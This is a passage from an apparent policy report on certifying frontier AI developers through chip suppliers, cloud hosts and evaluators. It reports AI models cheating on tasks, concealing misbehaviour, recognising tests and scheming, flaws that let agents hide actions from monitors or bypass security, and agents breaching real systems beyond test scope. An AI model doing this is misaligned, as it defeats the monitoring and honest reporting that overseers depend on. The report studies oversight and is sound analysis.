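Location verification could catch some of the resale that invoices miss. The method Transformer describes uses "landmark" servers in known places. A landmark sends a message to a chip, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

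maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark by fibre. Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip is meant to be nearby. A reply from Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds by fibre, or about 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen. A smuggler could leave a server in Malaysia to forward the messages to China, but forwarding would also take time.

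A slow reply is harder to interpret, because congestion or an indirect cable route may have delayed the reply of a chip that hasn't moved. An operator can also add delay but cannot remove it. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but it is much weaker evidence that a chip has moved. It also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, since a thief who extracted the key could answer from anywhere. A chip that never replies may be broken, switched off or in another country, so the authority needs a rule for chips that don't reply.

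Transformer reports that the technique already had commercial uses in 2025, and that researchers had demonstrated it for AI security on H100 chips. Nvidia has since put a related system, Fleet Intelligence, into service. The software uses readings from servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

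*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the free tool. Neoclouds are younger cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found that it had not disclosed any enforcement procedures or penalties. A certifier could use the data today as supporting evidence, but to rely on it for more than that, the certifier would need to know what happens to a customer that switches the software off.

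Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes a Senate text that would require location verification in covered chips within 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which drew on a congressional press release, said this version also required location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the House version did not compel companies to add tracking or remote shut-off, and would accept existing security practices.

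By November 2026 the bill was part of the Senate's annual defence legislation, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final package, which Congress had yet to pass. She writes that it would direct the Commerce Department to require either "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A certifier should watch how the department defines inventory monitoring, because a stock list that a customer fills in would be much weaker evidence than a timed reply from the chip. The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, so a supplier would have a legal duty to disclose some unfavourable information about its customers.

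### What the chips are running

The most promising method for learning what a chip is doing is remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the software it runs. The process usually works as follows:

1. The manufacturer places a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the chip starts, its hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the low-level software and settings it has loaded.
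3. An outside verifier sends a random number, so that the operator cannot replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the fingerprint.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

Fleet Intelligence includes attestation for Nvidia's two most recent generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says this attestation confirms that components are authentic and their configuration is intact. This helps security because tampered low-level software could help a thief copy model weights. However, the attestation does not identify the model on the chip. A developer could use the same approved settings to train a chemistry tutor or a model that gives advice on nerve agents.

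Attestation can in principle extend to the training program itself, if the server's main processor also computes a fingerprint of that program and signs it. Someone would then have to read the program and decide whether it was acceptable. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, so a developer that revised its code every day would need a new review every day. Even an approved program could train a dangerous model from unsuitable data, unless the attestation also covered the data.

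Lawmakers treat this kind of check as a subject for research. The Senate text that PolicyRisk summarises would give the Commerce Department a year to study additional protections, including "workload verification", and up to two more years to require any it judged appropriate. On that timetable, a law passed at the end of 2026 might not lead to a requirement until the end of 2029. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

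| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Who bought the chip | Sales records, ownership and end-user checks | In use; US law requires checks for many exports |
| Where the chip is | Signal delay, server readings, site visits | In use; Nvidia requires its tool only of non-US neoclouds, and legislation is pending |
| Whether the chip and its settings are genuine | Remote attestation | Available on recent Nvidia chips |
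| What model the chip is training or running | Workload verification | Research |

### A known owner with an unknown tenant

A rental can defeat a supplier's checks even when nobody has moved or resold a chip. Suppose an American cloud company has a subsidiary in Malaysia with 5,000 H100s, and the subsidiary rents 2,000 of them to a developer nobody has vetted. The November rule introduced a general licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but it exempts recipients whose ultimate parent is American, provided the exporter files monthly reports. The supplier can truthfully say that it sold the chips to a known company and that they are still in Malaysia.

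If the developer has a Chinese parent, the separate limit on remote access applies, since 2,000 H100s amount to nearly 32 million TPP and the limit is 12 million. WilmerHale notes that this is true even if the data centre is American-owned. Katten adds that the rule also covers a developer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company, and that a data centre needs authorisation if it starts such a service after the original sale. Smaller sites may also need a licence, because BIS interprets a 2023 control as covering chips for any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. If a site with 1,000 H100s rented 600 to such a company, the rented chips would be under the limit, at 9.5 million TPP, but would provide more than half of the site's computing power.

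These provisions make the data centre responsible for later tenants, but they don't let the supplier see who those tenants are. Fleet Intelligence could report all 5,000 chips as genuine and correctly located without identifying the developer that rented 2,000 of them. The remote-access limit does not apply to a developer with no connection to a restricted country, even one that is careless about safety.

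A supplier could attest to more by using its contracts. Katten advises data-centre businesses to prohibit restricted use and resale, to reserve the right to audit customers and suspend service, and to track how much computing each customer group receives. A chip supplier could demand similar terms from data centres, along with a regular list of their large tenants. Most of the evidence would then come from the data centre, and the supplier would mainly add commercial pressure to produce it.

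### The supplier's part of a certificate

A supplier would contribute most by attesting to the number, type and peak speed of the chips it delivered to a developer. This would give the authority an upper limit on the capacity that those chips added, even if the developer has no separate host. It would also help the authority test a developer's claim about how much of its computing takes place on rated hosts' machines. If the developer claims nine-tenths, but a supplier has delivered 50,000 chips to the developer's own building, the authority has a reason to ask what those chips are used for.

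Suppliers' count of a developer's chips is complete only if every supplier reports and the developer has not bought chips second-hand. Google designs its own AI chips, so an outside seller's invoices would miss much of its capacity. With those limits, suppliers could support a certificate's hardware claims: how many chips the developer owns, whether they are genuine and, where tracking works, which country they are in. Claims about how the developer tests, guards or releases its models would need other evidence.

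## What an evaluation firm can certify

An evaluator can examine things that a cloud host or chip supplier rarely sees, such as how a model behaves, what its developer already knows about it, and whether its safeguards work. Evaluators are therefore the most likely to meet the first premise, that the intermediary can see what matters. But their access depends on the developer's consent, and in 2026 it ranged from remote access to a single model to a desk and a laptop inside the company.

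### Testing a model, reviewing a report and auditing a company

The word "evaluation" is often used for three kinds of work that support very different certificates. Suppose a developer claims that its coding agents will not secretly sabotage the software they write. An evaluator could test the claim by giving the model 500 programming tasks and checking the results. It could instead review the developer's own report and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Or it could audit the organisation to find out whether the company monitors its agents, who reads the alarms, and whether managers have ever delayed a release because of one.

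METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it remote access to the finished model, to a "railfree" version, and to the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR (2026) concluded, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It cautioned that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and so asked readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

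In a report review, the evaluator looks for flaws in an argument the developer has written. Anthropic publishes risk reports that include a section on automated research, which covers the risk that AI systems speed up the development of more powerful ones. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw a draft of the company's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the February 2026 report. METR had also interviewed key employees for its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage.

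This access was enough for METR to disagree with Anthropic. METR (2026) wrote in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the survey showed little about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

Only a reviewer who can read both the public and private versions of a developer's risk report can tell the public whether one fairly summarizes the other. METR's reviewers read both versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the two versions. In the public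 one, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In the private one, it put the central estimate just below a factor of two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

A report review starts from the developer's choice of questions and evidence. If the company left out an awkward experiment, the reviewer might never learn of it. Tests that a developer commissions to support its own claims have a similar limitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards, or provide additional evidence for them.

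Auditing the whole organisation gives the evaluator more say over where to look. Brundage and colleagues recommend it partly to avoid what they call abstraction errors, such as judging a company by one carefully tested model. METR (2025) planned broader assessments of this kind, covering the risk that each company "as an entity" might lose control of its AI.

In a trial between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in agents working inside the companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The trial was closer to an organisational audit than a product test is, but one month spent on four companies and one type of risk would not support a general certificate of safety.

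### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two evaluators can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much checking supports a conclusion. The levels grade the audit, and an auditor could reach a damning conclusion at any level, so a developer with an AAL-2 audit is not necessarily safer than one with an AAL-1 audit.

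- **AAL-1** was the peak of existing practice in January 2026. The auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier developers in general.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also takes a broader view of risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for developers closest to the state of the art.
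- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, with the auditor taking fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks. Brundage and colleagues do not consider it technically or organisationally feasible yet, and recommend research and early trials at the leading companies.
- **AAL-4** would let an auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either, and the paper expects trials of it to come after those of AAL-3.

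Suppose a developer claims that none of its unreleased models has tried to escape its controls. At AAL-1, an auditor might test one model and record the company's statement about the others. At AAL-2, it could read incident records and question staff. At AAL-4, it would have to be confident that the company had not hidden an incident, or an entire model, from those records. Evidence from hosts and suppliers would help, because an unexplained cluster of chips would be a reason to suspect a hidden model.

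A finding at any level can become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They would attach conditions to every finding and have it lapse automatically when a condition no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance, review the company again after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. On this view, a fixed one-year certificate would be unsuitable for a model updated every month.

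A certificate would also need to state its scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors as a group to cover four types of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction. Even an excellent AAL-2 audit of unintended behaviour might reveal nothing about whether a thief could steal the model weights.

### Evaluators inside the companies

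The 2026 pilots gave evaluators much more access than an ordinary model test does. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to CNA, a Singapore news outlet. Both worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building.

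The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents bypass security restrictions. An outsider who tested only the public model could hardly have found the first. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. They had also assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. A certificate issued on this evidence would have relied on an independent account of the flaws and OpenAI's unverified statement that it had fixed them.

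An investigation in the same summer shows how little time evaluators may get on site. In July, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, at first with two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) The team had so much material that it gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An authority relying on that investigation would be relying partly on software, and would need to know which findings a person had checked.

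On 15 October, Anthropic offered the closest access. CNA reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without the architecture, METR might be unable to supply the model's size, which an authority would need to estimate training compute from the model's design.

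METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, began in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact some of it. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights, plus access like an employee's.

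A certifier should be cautious about favourable reports from the first tier, because a developer that can refuse publication can choose which results the public sees. If ten first-tier evaluators examined a company and three found serious problems, readers might see only the seven favourable reports. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but a certifier could not rule it out from the published reports alone.

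UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the permanent examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but METR examines Anthropic under an agreement with the company, while a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers.

METR separately assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff examined internal benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. They interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

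METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the measured rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

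Access to internal data clearly affected METR's estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included data from newer, unreleased models. An evaluator with this access still has to decide which internal evidence deserves weight. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

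On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, partly to meet its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The four assignments differ considerably:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has the most detailed brief. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says it will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
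- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. METR can examine saved versions of the model and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within that run. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains.
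- **Goodfire** will analyse models' internal workings during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to make improvements, although it will publish some findings as well.

Goodfire's work may improve safety more than a formal report would, but it resembles technical consulting and would be hard to use as a certificate. Mowshowitz (2026) makes much the same point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and argues that the agreements as a whole fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves individual members of the evaluators' teams and decides which of its employees they can interview. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

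OpenAI argues that different investigations need different access, and says that evaluators will receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code and training data. This is reasonable for testing one claim but less satisfactory for certification, because an auditor who can only meet selected employees cannot easily discover a problem that the company has overlooked or would prefer not to disclose.

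The table compares staffing and publication terms, drawing on CNA, Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz.

| Arrangement | People and time | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two researchers, three weeks | Broad public summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had |
| METR's research assessment at Anthropic | About two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
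| METR embedded at Anthropic | Six staff, announced on 15 October | No veto over findings; Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect |

METR's embedded work at Anthropic looks closest to assurance level AAL-2, because METR relies less on the company's statements and can study its practices as well as its models. Most of the pilots, though, focus on unintended behaviour by AI systems. SecureBio's review concerns misuse, but none of the pilots focuses mainly on information security as a whole or on social effects.

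### The argument over redaction

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement on redactions, in which METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

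Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But the removed details would show exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research, and he argued that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was studying.

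This argument is better than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets because publication could do harm, but it is difficult for outsiders to assess. McCandlish acknowledged that the information was also commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Commercial interest and concern for safety both favoured secrecy, so a reader cannot tell how much each contributed to a particular deletion.

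METR accepts some redaction. In its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, it called it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental disclosure of sensitive intellectual property. In November, it replied that it had submitted a report of about 100 pages, and that after the redactions the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considered ideal. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Readers lose more by seeing only the conclusion when the evidence is ambiguous, because another expert might have reached a different one.

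Facts that are relevant to safety are often valuable to competitors too. For example, a new training method might be a company's main advantage and also the reason its models have become harder to monitor. CNA reported that this overlap was a central obstacle in negotiations between developers and evaluators.

Certification partly solves this problem because the authority that issues a certificate can read things the public cannot. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. An authority that read METR's 100 pages in confidence could question the evaluator about the ambiguous evidence without revealing anything to the developer's competitors. The public would still have to take the result on trust, but two organisations would have seen the evidence.

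For certification, an evaluator's right to disclose redactions matters more than the number of pages a developer removes. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions, so readers could not distinguish a complete summary from one with an important finding missing. By contrast, the *Frontier Risk Report* states at the start that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. That assurance makes the report much more useful to readers, even if they don't know what the companies removed.

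An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement limits its use of evidence from employees. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish information from staff discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against errors and office rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over employees' first-hand accounts, which may be the best evidence of a careless practice. The right to disclose a refusal is a useful safeguard, since a certifier could learn something from repeated refusals.

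### Why a passed test may not predict behaviour

Even with perfect access and no redactions, an evaluator tests a model on a limited number of occasions. If it runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate in such tests is below roughly:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ *n*

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the developer's agents would fail 3,000 times in a million similar tasks. That might be acceptable if each failure were a typing error, but not if each were an attempt to break into another company's computers.

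The formula also assumes that the tests resemble the work the model will do later, but often they don't. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for tendencies such as self-preservation and helping people to misuse them. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated settings with some of the safeguards outside the model switched off. This is a sensible way to study a model's own tendencies, but customers use the model with those safeguards on and in situations the testers may not have imagined, so the results describe a different system. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes another mismatch, that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots answering a user's question. An agent that works with tools for hours has many more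 opportunities to go wrong.

More troublingly, models may recognise tests and behave differently in them. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that frontier models in controlled tests behaved in ways consistent with scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Apollo Research says later joint work showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial situational awareness, or understanding of its circumstances, and saw it reasoning about the evaluation environment.

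A model that recognises tests can be much more likely to pass an evaluation without behaving any better in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks. If it can't tell tests from real work, 1,000 tests should produce about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in 10,000. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, the evaluator should expect only one failure and has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none and passing the model.

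GPT-5.6 Sol had some obvious bad tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI might also catch something worse. If a future model showed far fewer bad tendencies, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an evaluator would need deep access to internal systems to tell whether this had happened, which is a strong argument for embedded work. A certifier therefore cannot simply treat fewer detected incidents as a sign of a safer developer.

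Tests can also be too easy for the models that take them. METR measures a model's software ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Measuring a long horizon requires many difficult tasks, which take a lot of human work to create and check. METR's June result for GPT-5.6 Sol was particularly uncertain because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one case it obtained hidden material that gave away the expected answer.

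METR reported three estimates, depending on how it treated the cheating:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Under a certification rule that set a limit of, say, 48 hours, whether the model passed would depend on how the evaluator treated cheating. METR still judged that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Without a robust result of its own, it had to rely more on the developer. The problem persisted in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities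 are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

The breach of Hugging Face came a few weeks after METR's June post. METR had made no promise about such an event. It had mainly tested what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, and its reassurance was about how likely OpenAI was to notice catastrophic misalignment. A buyer who had treated the post as a general certificate of OpenAI's safety would have learned in July that its scope was narrower.

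An evaluator can avoid inviting that mistake by making narrower statements. It could attest that a named model, tested in a stated month, did not complete a stated set of dangerous tasks, even with certain safeguards switched off. With embedded access, it could also attest that it searched the monitoring records of a particular training run and found no attempt at sabotage, and say how much of the search AI agents did. It could not responsibly attest that the model will never attempt sabotage or that the developer's next model will behave the same way.

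### When the evaluator causes the harm

Testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, an evaluator usually builds an artificial network, called a cyber range, and tells the model to break into it. If the evaluator configures the range badly, the model may be able to reach real computers and attack them too.

Several developers had incidents of this kind in 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had entered real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. An ITPro headline attributed incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by Irregular, an AI testing firm.

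An authority would not remove the risk by bringing the testing in-house, because government testers have had problems too. OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases exceeded the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation. That evaluation had begun on 25 July, in controlled ranges that imitated real networks. OpenAI's response included work on monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and clearer procedures for notifying others of incidents.

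These cases are awkward for certification because it isn't obvious whose record they should count against. If an evaluator tells a model to attack a target that turns out to be real, whoever built the test is mainly at fault. But the developer supplied the model and could have insisted on checking the test environment first. The model's conduct may matter too, since a certifier should want to know if the model encountered signs of a real company's network and continued anyway. An incident report would therefore need to separate the faulty setup from what the model did once it was outside the test environment.

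Sharing an evaluator also spreads its mistakes. If a firm repeats a configuration error for each client, the incidents will occur at several companies at once. The authority might also have to reconsider every certificate that relied on the firm's cyber tests, including those of developers whose models had stayed inside the range.

An evaluator with weak security can cause harm, because it may hold sensitive information from several competing developers. METR disclosed two incidents from 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. It also said that an initial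 scan had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties during its evaluations.

OpenAI's rule that evaluators' devices must stay on the premises makes more sense in this light, although it also slows their work and makes them more dependent on their host. A certifier would want to know about near misses like METR's. But unless every evaluator has to report them, one that does so voluntarily will look less secure than a competitor that doesn't.

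## Who chooses and pays the intermediary

The second premise in the case for delegated certification is that the intermediary reports truthfully. Whether it does depends partly on its honesty and partly on what the developer can do to it afterwards. An evaluator that loses business by admitting a near miss or reporting bad news about a customer has a reason to stay quiet.

Independence, in this sense, has four parts:

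- Selection: who chooses the intermediary, and who can replace it next year.
- Payment: who pays, how much, and whether the amount depends on the result. Free computing counts as payment.
- Ownership: whether the intermediary and the developer hold shares in each other, or share an owner.
- Freedom from retaliation: whether the intermediary's staff, and the developer's employees who help them, can report bad news without losing their jobs, access or future work.

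An intermediary can have some of these without the others. For example, a nonprofit that takes no fees may still need the developer's permission to enter the building.

### Polluters, motorists and bond issuers

The best evidence that these arrangements affect what auditors write comes from Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit yearly audits by certified private firms, which the plants hire and pay. The rules look strict, because the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm can audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor can lose its certification for a false report.

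*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system produced unreliable reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

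With the state regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They randomly placed about half of them under a different system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
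4. In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut such reports by about 80 per cent. Better auditors did not explain the improvement, because it remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the work of audit firms that operated under both systems at once. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

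Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But they give reasons to think each change depends on the others. Without back-checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business. And if an auditor's fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, the auditor would have a reason to skip it.

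Unlike auditors in Gujarat, vehicle emissions testers in New York State cannot compete on price because the state fixes it, but competition still seems to have encouraged leniency. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests that 11,423 private facilities carried out between 2007 and 2010. Motorists whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same facility the next year. A test cost at most about $27, but servicing and repairing a typical older car could bring in more than $2,000 a year, so losing a customer could cost a facility much more than the test fee.

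Each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjustment for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Because only 7 per cent of cars failed, one extra competitor meant that roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. New facilities were especially lenient. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. Competitors were not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, but the comparison with in-house facilities makes other explanations less plausible.

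An authority might therefore make reports less reliable by licensing many evaluators and letting developers choose among them. Bennett and colleagues mention a similar finding from finance, where bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market.

Bond ratings also provide evidence about how payment affects ratings. Investors originally paid agencies to assess how likely a company was to repay its debts. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category and the difference disappeared. The average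 issuer's interest rate fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved it $51,000 a year.

A general improvement in companies' finances should have raised both agencies' ratings, so it would not explain why S&P caught up. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds with a larger conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues identified by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) presents a more favourable view of issuer payment, arguing that a contract with the issuer gives an agency better access to private information. It finds that the agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. Issuer payment might have made ratings both more generous for some bonds and better informed overall. The same trade-off exists in AI, where an evaluator on good terms with a developer may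 learn more but be less willing to publish what it learns.

### A market with a handful of clients

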